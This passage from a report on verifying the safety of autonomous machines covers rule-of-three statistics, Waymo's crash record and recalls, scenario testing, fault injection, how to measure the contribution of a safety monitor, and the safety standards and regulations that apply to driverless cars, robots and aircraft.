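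$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This 95% upper bound is often called the rule of three. After 10,000 trips without a collision, the company can be 95% confident that the collision rate is no higher than three per 10,000 trips. To support the earlier limit of 0.0005 per trip, it needs 6,000 trips without a collision. A fleet of 1,000 robots making 20 trips a day each would complete them in less than a day.

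If one collision happens, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs 58% more trips to support the same limit. With two collisions, it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

Deaths are much rarer, so comparing death rates takes many more miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' true death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

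Driverless cars have now nearly covered the first of those distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. A single fatal crash over Waymo's mileage puts the upper bound at 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. With no fatal crashes, the bound would be 1.10, almost exactly the human rate. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and does not publish one.

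### How software updates weaken the record

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the record, but a software update can change it immediately. The insurance paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) therefore treats every release as a sudden change in risk. It analyses 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities. More than 90% of those miles came from three of the cities, and in each city they were spread thinly over many releases.

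Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. Suppose one release stays on the road for a month:

- If it has no fatal crash, the upper bound is about 18 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human death rate. The month proves almost nothing about deaths.
- If it has no crash with a serious injury, the upper bound is about 0.18 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21, so the company could just about show that the release is no worse.
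- At Waymo's current rate, it would have about 11 crashes with an injury of any kind. If a bad update doubled that number, the company would probably notice within the month.

Miles driven on earlier releases still provide some evidence about a new one, because most of the software carries over. How much evidence they provide depends on what the update changed and can't be determined from statistics alone.

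### Scenario tests

Ordinary driving is a slow way to test for rare dangers because most of it is uneventful. In a *scenario test*, engineers stage a particular danger on a track or in simulation and repeat it with different speeds, distances and lighting.

Suppose a child runs in front of the delivery robot on one trip in 1,000. If the robot completes 3,000 realistic simulations of this without a collision, its probability of failing in that situation is at most 0.001, with 95% confidence. Its risk of hitting a running child is then at most one in a million per trip. Showing the same thing with ordinary deliveries would take three million trips without such a collision.

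To estimate the robot's total risk, engineers add up all the scenarios:

$$\text{risk per trip} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often scenario *i* occurs and $p_i$ is the probability that the robot fails in it. If children run out ten times as often as the company assumed, that part of the risk is ten times as high. A scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is.

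Waymo has used scenario tests to study fatal crashes without waiting for its own cars to be involved in any. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

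The 82% result is better evidence of collision avoidance, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. Not speeding may often have been enough to avoid starting a crash. But both results come from the company's own simulations, and human crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that only software makes.

### Fault injection

A safety monitor also has to cope with broken parts. Engineers cannot wait for each part to fail on its own, so they cause faults on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. They might freeze a sensor reading, delay a message or corrupt a value in memory, then check whether the machine still reaches a safe state.

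The difficulty is choosing which faults to inject and when. A false command to accelerate does little harm on an empty road, but it could be fatal just as the car ahead brakes. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a tool built to find dangerous combinations of fault and timing. The researchers tested it in simulated traffic on two driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from the Chinese company Baidu.

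DriveFI replaces values inside the driving software, such as a braking command or the distance to another vehicle, with extreme ones. The researchers counted a fault as dangerous if it left the car with less free road than it needed to stop. Simulating all 98,400 combinations of fault and moment would have taken 615 days, so they trained a statistical model of how errors spread through the software and used it to pick out the faults most likely to be dangerous.

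This search found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while random injection found none in several weeks. A team that used only random injection could therefore have wrongly concluded that the systems tolerated faults well.

The 561 faults DriveFI found are more useful as a list of tests than as an estimate of the failure rate, because DriveFI looked for the worst moments and the study does not show how often such faults occur on the road. Engineers can inject each fault with the safety monitor on and again with it off to measure how many hazards the monitor prevents.

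### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the longest public record of driving without a human at the wheel. Waymo gives these crash rates through June 2026, per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

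The company counts all crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, it uses police records from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the injury benchmark, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

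Waymo researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their latest study in that journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The 95% figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's rates imply that its cars had about three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance in the count of three, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

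### How much depends on the comparison?

Waymo corrects for injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities.

A driverless taxi often travels with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes involving driverless cars from several companies with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Because the two sets of records use different definitions, Jang had an AI model sort the companies' written descriptions into the national sample's categories. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car was carrying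 someone, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% too. A rough test is to assume that all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as the crashes of occupied cars in Jang's data. The reduction in injury crashes would then be about 72%, and also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to about 59%. The exact figure is debatable, but these two objections cannot account for the whole improvement.

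The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, though the age of the cars seems to matter little. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody knows how Waymo compares with sober drivers alone, because there are no public data on how many miles sober drivers cover. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's traffic. That is fair, but a regulator could reasonably expect a machine to do better than an average that includes drunk drivers.

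Jang cites a 2026 study from outside the company that supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years.

If false alarms often made Waymo's cars brake needlessly, other drivers would run into the back of them. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Needless braking could explain some of these crashes, but so could inattention by the drivers behind. Since even rear-end crashes fell, any harm from needless braking is smaller than the benefit.

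### Failures that crash rates did not reveal

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in September 2025, while the company's crash figures were excellent. No crash resulted, so the problem could not have appeared in those figures.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, traces the fault to an interaction between a new software release and an existing feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Earlier driving did not reveal the fault because the interaction began with that release.

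Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software for 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that NHTSA wrote to Waymo a week after the update about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update.

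In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's school bus update had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The cars therefore still passed school buses, but the update may have made this less frequent. The defect was on the road for only about two months before the update, so later incidents could outnumber earlier ones even if the rate had fallen. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*). To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after it.

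On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs.

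Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. In November it issued another recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes, so the June update had evidently not covered every case. That recall and a second one, about police hand signals, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). None of this affects the company's headline crash figures, which cover only surface streets.

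In another case, the car detected the hazard but didn't respond strongly enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but still drove into the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it recognised the flood.

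### Avride and the human monitor

Avride, whose cars carry passengers on Uber's platform in Dallas, uses a human safety monitor who sits in the driver's seat and takes over if the software makes a mistake. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a monitor on board. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow traffic, or hit objects partly blocking the lane. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

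One reason the operators did not prevent the crashes is that the software could swerve or change lanes with too little warning for them to react, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride filed in August for 223 vehicles.

Avride's updates limited sideways manoeuvres and stopped the car from changing lanes when the software detected a possible conflict. A later update warns the operator of a likely collision. The limits make the task controller safer, and the warning helps the monitor. But timing was the original problem, and the warning is useful only if it comes early enough.

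Avride says that its incidents per mile have steadily fallen, according to The Machine Record, a register of accidents involving machines. The software could have improved, or the operators could have become better at catching its mistakes. Data on how often operators took over, which Avride reviewed for its recall, would help distinguish these explanations. If takeovers per mile fell along with crashes, the software probably improved, but if takeovers rose, the operators may have been preventing more crashes.

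### What a crash rate hides about the monitor

The same problem arises when the monitor is a machine. Imagine two fleets that each have one crash per 10 million miles:

| | Dangerous mistakes by the task controller | Share the monitor misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | One per 5 million miles | 50% | One per 10 million miles |
| Fleet B | One per 10,000 miles | 0.1% | One per 10 million miles |

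Fleet B's monitor is 500 times less likely than Fleet A's to miss a mistake, but the two fleets have identical crash records. If a sensor fault disabled the monitors, Fleet A would have twice as many crashes and Fleet B a thousand times as many. The companies would need to know the size of this increase to decide whether a car may finish its trip after its monitor fails. Applying the two-channel argument to a fleet like this also requires separate evidence about the controller and the monitor.

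Waymo's crash rate depends on the task controller, any separate safety functions, the remote staff, the choice of roads and the reactions of other drivers, and the company's public figures cannot be used to separate these effects. Auto GCAS is easier to judge because it acts when the pilot has not, and investigators can often work out what would have happened otherwise.

To measure the monitor's contribution, a company would have to record five kinds of data. The numbers below are invented, for a fleet that drives one million miles:

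| Data | Example | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on the monitor, meaning cases where the task controller alone would have crashed | 42 | Replay the recorded driving in simulation and review near misses |
| Interventions by the monitor | 500 | Count them in the vehicle's log |
| False alarms | 460 | Replay each intervention and check whether the danger was real |
| Missed detections | 2 | Review crashes, near misses and a random sample of quiet driving |
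| Crashes with the monitor disabled in simulation | 42 | Run the same situations without it |

Suppose the monitor detected 40 of the 42 dangers but acted too late in five of those cases, and one false alarm caused a rear-end collision. The fleet would then have had eight crashes: two from missed dangers, five from late responses and one from the false alarm. Without the monitor it would have had 42, so the monitor reduced crashes by 81%, but the public crash record would show only the eight that happened.

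Better detection could have prevented at most two of the eight crashes in these data, while acting sooner could have prevented five. But acting sooner might add to the 460 false alarms, one of which caused a crash.

Missed detections are the hardest errors to count because a monitor does not log a danger it did not detect. Engineers can look for them by running a slower, more accurate detector over the recordings. Including a random sample of uneventful driving is important because a team that reviews only crashes will overlook every miss that ended harmlessly.

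The simulations are also uncertain because nobody knows whether a pedestrian the monitor braked for would have stepped back if the car had kept going. A simulator in which pedestrians always keep walking will overcount the collisions the monitor prevented. Engineers can partly check the simulator by comparing its pedestrians with recordings of real ones whom the car passed without braking.

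## What do standards and laws require?

A company that wants to sell a delivery robot must consider both standards and laws. Standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ASTM International and UL, and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, though, regulators presume that a machine meets the law if its maker has followed an officially recognised standard.

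Most of these standards and laws require some combination of a stated reliability for the safety function, independence of that function from the task, a defined response to danger, and a safety case.

### How reliable must the safety function be?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*. ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has five *performance levels*, from a to e. Designers choose a performance level by judging how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. A delivery robot needs level d if it could break a pedestrian's leg and works among people all day, but is slow enough for most of them to step aside.

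Level d allows between 0.0000001 and 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour, the same range as the second level of IEC 61508. At the upper limit, one robot running continuously would have a dangerous failure about once every 114 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots running ten hours a day would have one every 100 days, although a failure would injure someone only if a person was in the way.

Engineers calculate the failure rate for this band from the failure rates of parts such as sensors, relays and processors. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards assign no failure rate to software mistakes and control them through reviews and tests during development. The band also excludes cases where a scanner is working perfectly but cannot detect a dark coat. A level d rating therefore doesn't mean that the robot misses only one pedestrian in a million.

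For industrial robots, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made performance level d the default for nearly all safety functions. The 2025 edition instead sets requirements for individual functions, and it also incorporates the separation formula.

### Faults, and harm without a fault

Carmakers use two standards because a car can be dangerous with or without a defect. One of them, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a braking computer that loses a command. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still control the car. A driverless car has nobody to take control, so the third factor can't lower the rating.

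ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed. A neural network that misses a pedestrian in low sunlight is one example, and Uber's one-second suppression of braking would be another. The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers redesign the car to handle known hazards and use tests and road data to look for unknown ones. Nobody can count the unknown situations, so the company eventually has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

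Neither standard covers worn brake pads, because they are a mechanical problem. A company could comply with both standards and still need a separate rule for inspecting its brakes.

### Emergency braking in the United States

The US emergency-braking rule requires vehicles to pass specific tests rather than meet a failure rate. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic braking, pedestrian braking and collision warnings on all new light vehicles. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the braking must work at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 for a pedestrian.

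The rule also requires tests for false alarms. A car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars. Without these tests, a manufacturer could pass by making the system brake for almost anything.

Large carmakers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, so the 2029 deadline still stands in December 2026, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is final.

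NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It has also requested data on false braking. High speeds make both collisions and false braking harder to avoid. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour and about 101 metres from 90, so the system has to distinguish real dangers from false ones at four times the distance.

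Perez reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Most new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay would mainly affect how well those systems have to perform in the hardest conditions. Pedestrians are most at risk from the delay, because current systems help them least at night.

### Independence from the task

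IEC 61508 gives designers a strong practical reason to separate the safety monitor from the task controller. If both run on one computer and the designers cannot show that the monitor and controller are sufficiently independent, all the software on that computer has to meet the safety requirements. A company that runs its monitor on the same processor as a large neural network might have to justify the network to the same standard, which nobody knows how to do. A small separate computer for the monitor is usually much cheaper.

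ISO 13849 also requires protection against faults within the safety function. In its Category 3 design, which makers often use for level d, no single fault may disable the function. For example, two processors might each be able to cut power to the motors. This redundancy doesn't help if both processors follow the same mistaken requirement.

ASTM F3269 applies runtime assurance to aircraft. Developers concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch and the backup controller (termed a "recovery function" in the standard). NASA designed its ground-collision avoidance software for small aircraft with this standard in mind, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024).

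### A defined response

Standards for industrial machines distinguish three ways of stopping. A machine can cut power to its motors at once, stop under control and then cut the power, or stop under control and keep the power on. ISO 10218 requires industrial robots to have an emergency stop that overrides all other robot controls and removes power from the motors.

That response suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid that responds the same way may fall on someone. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It was still in early drafting in 2025, and ISO standards commonly take about three years, so humanoid makers will probably have no finished text to certify against before 2027 or 2028. Until then, they have to adapt standards written mainly for machines that stay upright without power.

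The new United Nations rules on automated driving are less specific. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car in its safe state should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The rules specify when the car must reach this state but not how. That flexibility helps because the best manoeuvre depends on the road and on what has failed. But the Cruise car did its worst damage while pulling over, so assessors need to examine the manoeuvre as closely as the final position.

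### Safety cases in place of fixed tests

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led its writing. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular sensor, test or acceptable crash rate. The company's case must address long lists of possible problems, and an independent assessor then checks it. The company must also choose measurements that would show if one of its claims is false once the product is in use.

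The UN rules similarly rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Fixed tests are easier to enforce, but a company can tune its software to pass them, and no set of tests covers every street.

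The rules require a car to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, but vaguer, because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposed guidance favors no particular method and lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different benchmarks.

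The group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users, whom the car must protect. Some experts questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters put off a decision, though the rules already list animal behaviour among the situations a car may meet.

### Approval before sale

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out this procedure for fully automated vehicles.

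The UN body that writes vehicle rules adopted its automated-driving package on 24 June 2026, but the UN Regulation in the package cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month for the package to enter into force.

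In the EU, manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, without outside approval. But the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the manufacturer has followed every recognised standard. If the delivery robot's person detector keeps learning during operation and can trigger the brakes, the company will need such an assessment. The wording doesn't make clear whether the same applies to a network that the company trains once and then freezes.

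The EU's AI Act adds duties for some of the same components. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an independent assessment. The developer has to manage risks, check the training data, keep records and let a person halt the system safely. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

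The Act, as adopted in 2024, covered machinery in this way. Machine makers lobbied for an exemption from its direct requirements because the Machinery Regulation covers many of the same issues. A robot company should therefore check the amended text to see which law sets its duties.

### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets the standards and can investigate afterwards, but it doesn't approve a car before it goes on sale (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

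On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that the car met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an examination of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the day the rides began. Its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), describes a review of the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

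A rule about the brake pedal might require every car to have one, or it might only specify how a pedal must work if there is one. Tesla self-certified its Cybercab, while Amazon's driverless-taxi company Zoox petitioned NHTSA and got approval in July, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. But the existing standards apply until the agency finishes changing them.

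Tesla had answered NHTSA's 21 questions by early November. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version of its answers contains no information. Passengers and independent engineers therefore cannot judge Tesla's reasoning, although NHTSA can.

Even a favourable result would provide little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives, because the federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none includes a test of whether an automated driving system is competent. NHTSA deals with dangerous driving software mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did with Waymo's school bus failures.

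Approval before sale would have kept the Cybercab off the road until somebody outside Tesla had examined these questions. But approval does not guarantee safety, as the 737 MAX had official approval when it entered service. A single approval also becomes outdated quickly when software changes every few weeks. Waymo's school bus fault began with an update, so an assessor who checked the earlier version could not have found it. The UN rules address this by requiring manufacturers to monitor their cars and report problems after approval.

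### What would it take to certify an automatic override?

Auto GCAS, the system that steers F-16s away from the ground, has no established route to approval for small private aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored LeClair and colleagues to propose one for single-engine aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. Their roadmap isn't FAA policy, but it shows how regulators could put numbers on the system's three requirements:

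| Requirement | Failure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | A wrong activation creates a risk of collision | Once in 10,000 flight hours near airports, once in 100,000 in cruise |
| Do not interfere | The system activates needlessly | Once in 1,000 hours in cruise at 1,000 feet or more above mountains, once in 10 at the lowest heights it must allow |
| Prevent collisions | The system tries to avoid the ground and fails | Once in 1,000 hours |

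In cruise, the system is allowed to fail to prevent a crash 100 times as often as it is allowed to create a new danger. LeClair and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an aircraft about to hit the ground is likely to crash anyway, so a system that saves it most of the time is a large improvement. They limit this argument to systems that act in emergencies and say it should not excuse high failure rates in autonomous machines generally.

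The roadmap's limits are adapted from those for TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system. The limit on dangerous activations looks high for small aircraft. In cruise, the permitted rate is almost the same as the FAA's baseline for private flying, which is 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours from all causes. The roadmap therefore depends on pilots correcting nearly all dangerous activations.

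To see how much, take the roadmap's *risk ratio*, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose a tenth of fatal accidents are crashes into the ground, or about one per million hours, and the system prevents 90% of them. If dangerous activations happen at the permitted cruise rate and pilots fail to correct a fraction $x$ of them, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.1 + 10x}{1} = 0.1 + 10x.$$

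The system makes flying safer only if this is below 1, so pilots must correct more than 91% of the dangerous activations. LeClair and colleagues think pilots are likely to intervene correctly in daylight and good visibility. In cloud, where pilots most need the system, they would first have to compare several instruments to find out whether the activation was wrong.

The roadmap includes several protections against wrong activations. The pilot must get a clear warning and be able to disconnect the system immediately. The collision software must be independent of the autopilot's limits. It sends its commands through the autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates, so a single software failure could cause a wrong turn or climb but could not suddenly move the controls to their full extent.

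The software depends on its terrain map. Errors, gaps or corruption in the map caused nearly all the serious problems that developers first found in the military versions. The roadmap therefore requires checks on how suppliers produce the map and on whether the aircraft's copy is intact.

Flight tests alone cannot show that the limits are met. The team flew 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, recreated past crashes and found critical deficiencies in the software. Even 61.3 hours without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 20 hours. Supporting the limit of once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for large numbers of randomised simulations, which are useful only if the simulated sensor errors and pilots are realistic.

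Some existing safety rules would also have to change. For example, the manual for one Piper Cherokee autopilot requires pilots to disengage it below 800 feet, except on approach. Auto GCAS has to keep working down to 200 feet in cruise, so it would need an exception for emergencies.

### Which texts rank safety above the task?

Only a few of these requirements give safety a fixed priority over the task, and they mostly concern which command wins:

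| Text | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | The emergency stop overrides all other robot controls |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Stop controls have priority over start controls |
| ASTM F3269 | A recovery function takes over when the monitor detects that a limit is near |
| Auto GCAS roadmap | Avoiding new harm comes first, then avoiding interference, then preventing crashes |
| IEC 61508, ISO 13849, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Developers reduce risk to an acceptable level |
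| UL 4600 and the UN driving rules | The company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| AI Act | The developer judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| US emergency-braking rule | The car brakes in some tests and avoids needless braking in others |

The Machinery Regulation also ranks protective measures. Designers must remove a danger if they can, then guard against what remains, and only then rely on warnings.

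None of the texts requires safety to have strict priority. "Acceptable" and "unreasonable" risk work like the tolerable-risk threshold, but usually without a number. The company proposes the threshold, and an assessor, regulator or court may disagree, sometimes only after an accident.
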